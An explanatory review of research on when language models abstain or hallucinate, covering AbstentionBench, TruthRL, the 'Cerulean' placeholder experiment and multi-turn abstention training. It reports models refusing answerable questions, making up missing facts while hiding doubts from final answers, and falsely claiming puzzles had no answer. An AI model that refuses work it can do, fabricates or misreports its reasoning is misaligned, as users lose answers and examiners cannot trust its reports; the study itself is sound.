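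Models have improved quickly on this test. When the first version came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were barely above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26 or 28 per cent (the announcement gives both figures). The rates for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Version 1.1 has since made the test harder by dropping questions that most models could answer.

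The scores do not show which training methods produced the change. A low rate is also weak evidence of how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent, and a program that always abstained would score zero.

### Reasoning and needless refusals

Some training makes models less likely to stop where their knowledge stops. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog when a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

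To isolate the effect of training models to reason, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the versions they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average, and did worse even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often made up the missing information.

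The written reasoning sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. In the dog's case, a model might write that the weight is missing, assume one, and still give a dose. An examiner who sees only the answer would miss the warning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this happens because the reward favours definite answers. An instruction describing when a model should not answer increased abstention without causing many needless refusals, though the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

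These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the effect is not universal. In the test with invented and obscure paintings, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain much more. AbstentionBench also mostly tests whether a model notices a defect in the question, rather than whether it notices that it lacks a fact.

Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain on questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with a method that finds the questions a model never gets right in 256 attempts, relabels them "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate those labels. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and got 2.4 per cent right, down from 83.0 per cent before the training. It apparently had not learned when to write "I don't know". The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 2.7 per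 cent of the same problems and got 84.6 per cent right.

A single refusal can be hard to interpret. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked a multiple-choice question about what a vaccine vial monitor, a label on the vial, indicates. The options described the colours of a circle and a square. The model chose "I Don't Know", writing that the question lacked context. The paper presents this as a correct abstention on an underspecified question, although its answer key lists one of the colour options as right. The question is badly worded, so the model might have refused because of the wording, a gap in its knowledge, or both.

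### The option "Cerulean"

A model may also abstain because it is given the option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic puzzles in which a conclusion is either true or false, then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option, although it was never the right answer. The models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4-nano chose it on 69.4 per cent of one set of puzzles.

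When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated only the puzzles on which a model had chosen it, the models got about 66 per cent right. They conclude that the models could answer but declined to. This is only partly convincing, because guessing would get 50 per cent right. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, a score of 66 per cent would mean that it knew about a third of them. Under a rule that requires 75 per cent confidence, a model should abstain on puzzles it has a 66 per cent chance of getting right.

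Other results support their view better. In 40.6 per cent of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", an automated reader found that its written reasoning had reached the right conclusion. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the models replied at least 94.6 per cent of the time that the puzzle had no answer, although every puzzle had one.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. One wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." The researchers interpret this as models imitating the form of abstaining without being uncertain. But an uncertain model could write the same sentence if it chose whichever option let it avoid answering, so the test does not show whether the models were uncertain.

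The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the models chose it at most 7.4 per cent of the time. The problem may therefore be mostly limited to true-or-false questions, and it was smaller in larger models. Still, an examiner who lets a model answer "unknown" should first test it with that option on similar questions she knows it can answer. If it abstains on many of those, its abstentions on other questions don't show that it lacks the answers.

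### Asking again after "I don't know"

Single-question scores don't measure whether a model that abstains will keep abstaining under further questioning. The main tests of TruthRL, RLCR and He and colleagues' method include no follow-up questions, and neither does AA-Omniscience. Park and colleagues ask two questions, but in separate sessions. None of this work examines what happens when a model admits that it does not know and the examiner replies that it must have some idea.

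*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) comes closest to a multi-turn version of this training. It deals with conversations that may not yet contain enough information to solve a problem. In some training attempts, the model was rewarded for abstaining instead of for answering correctly. The table shows how the share of these attempts affected a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

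| Share of attempts that rewarded abstention | Score for solving the tasks | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

With a share of 10 per cent, the model became much better both at solving the tasks and at abstaining when it could not. At 50 per cent, it abstained well but lost more than half of its ability to solve the tasks. Training can therefore make a small model abstain appropriately mid-conversation. But in these conversations a user could still supply the missing information, whereas an examiner asks about facts the model never learned and may press it when it declines.

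Models without such training respond unpredictably to pressure. In the experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, insistence made some models abstain more, while a false answer already in the conversation made one abstain much less. A model that has already written "I don't know" might also stand by that answer, but this is a guess.

A direct test would start with questions on which a model abstains in several fresh sessions, press the model for four or five turns, and count how many abstentions turn into answers. It should apply the same pressure to questions the model answers correctly, because a model that retreats to "I don't know" whenever somebody objects also fails to show where its knowledge stops. Small losses at each turn would add up. If Gemini 4 Carbon answered one in five of its remaining abstentions at every turn, after four turns it would have answered about 60 per cent of the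 questions beyond its knowledge, up from 4 per cent.
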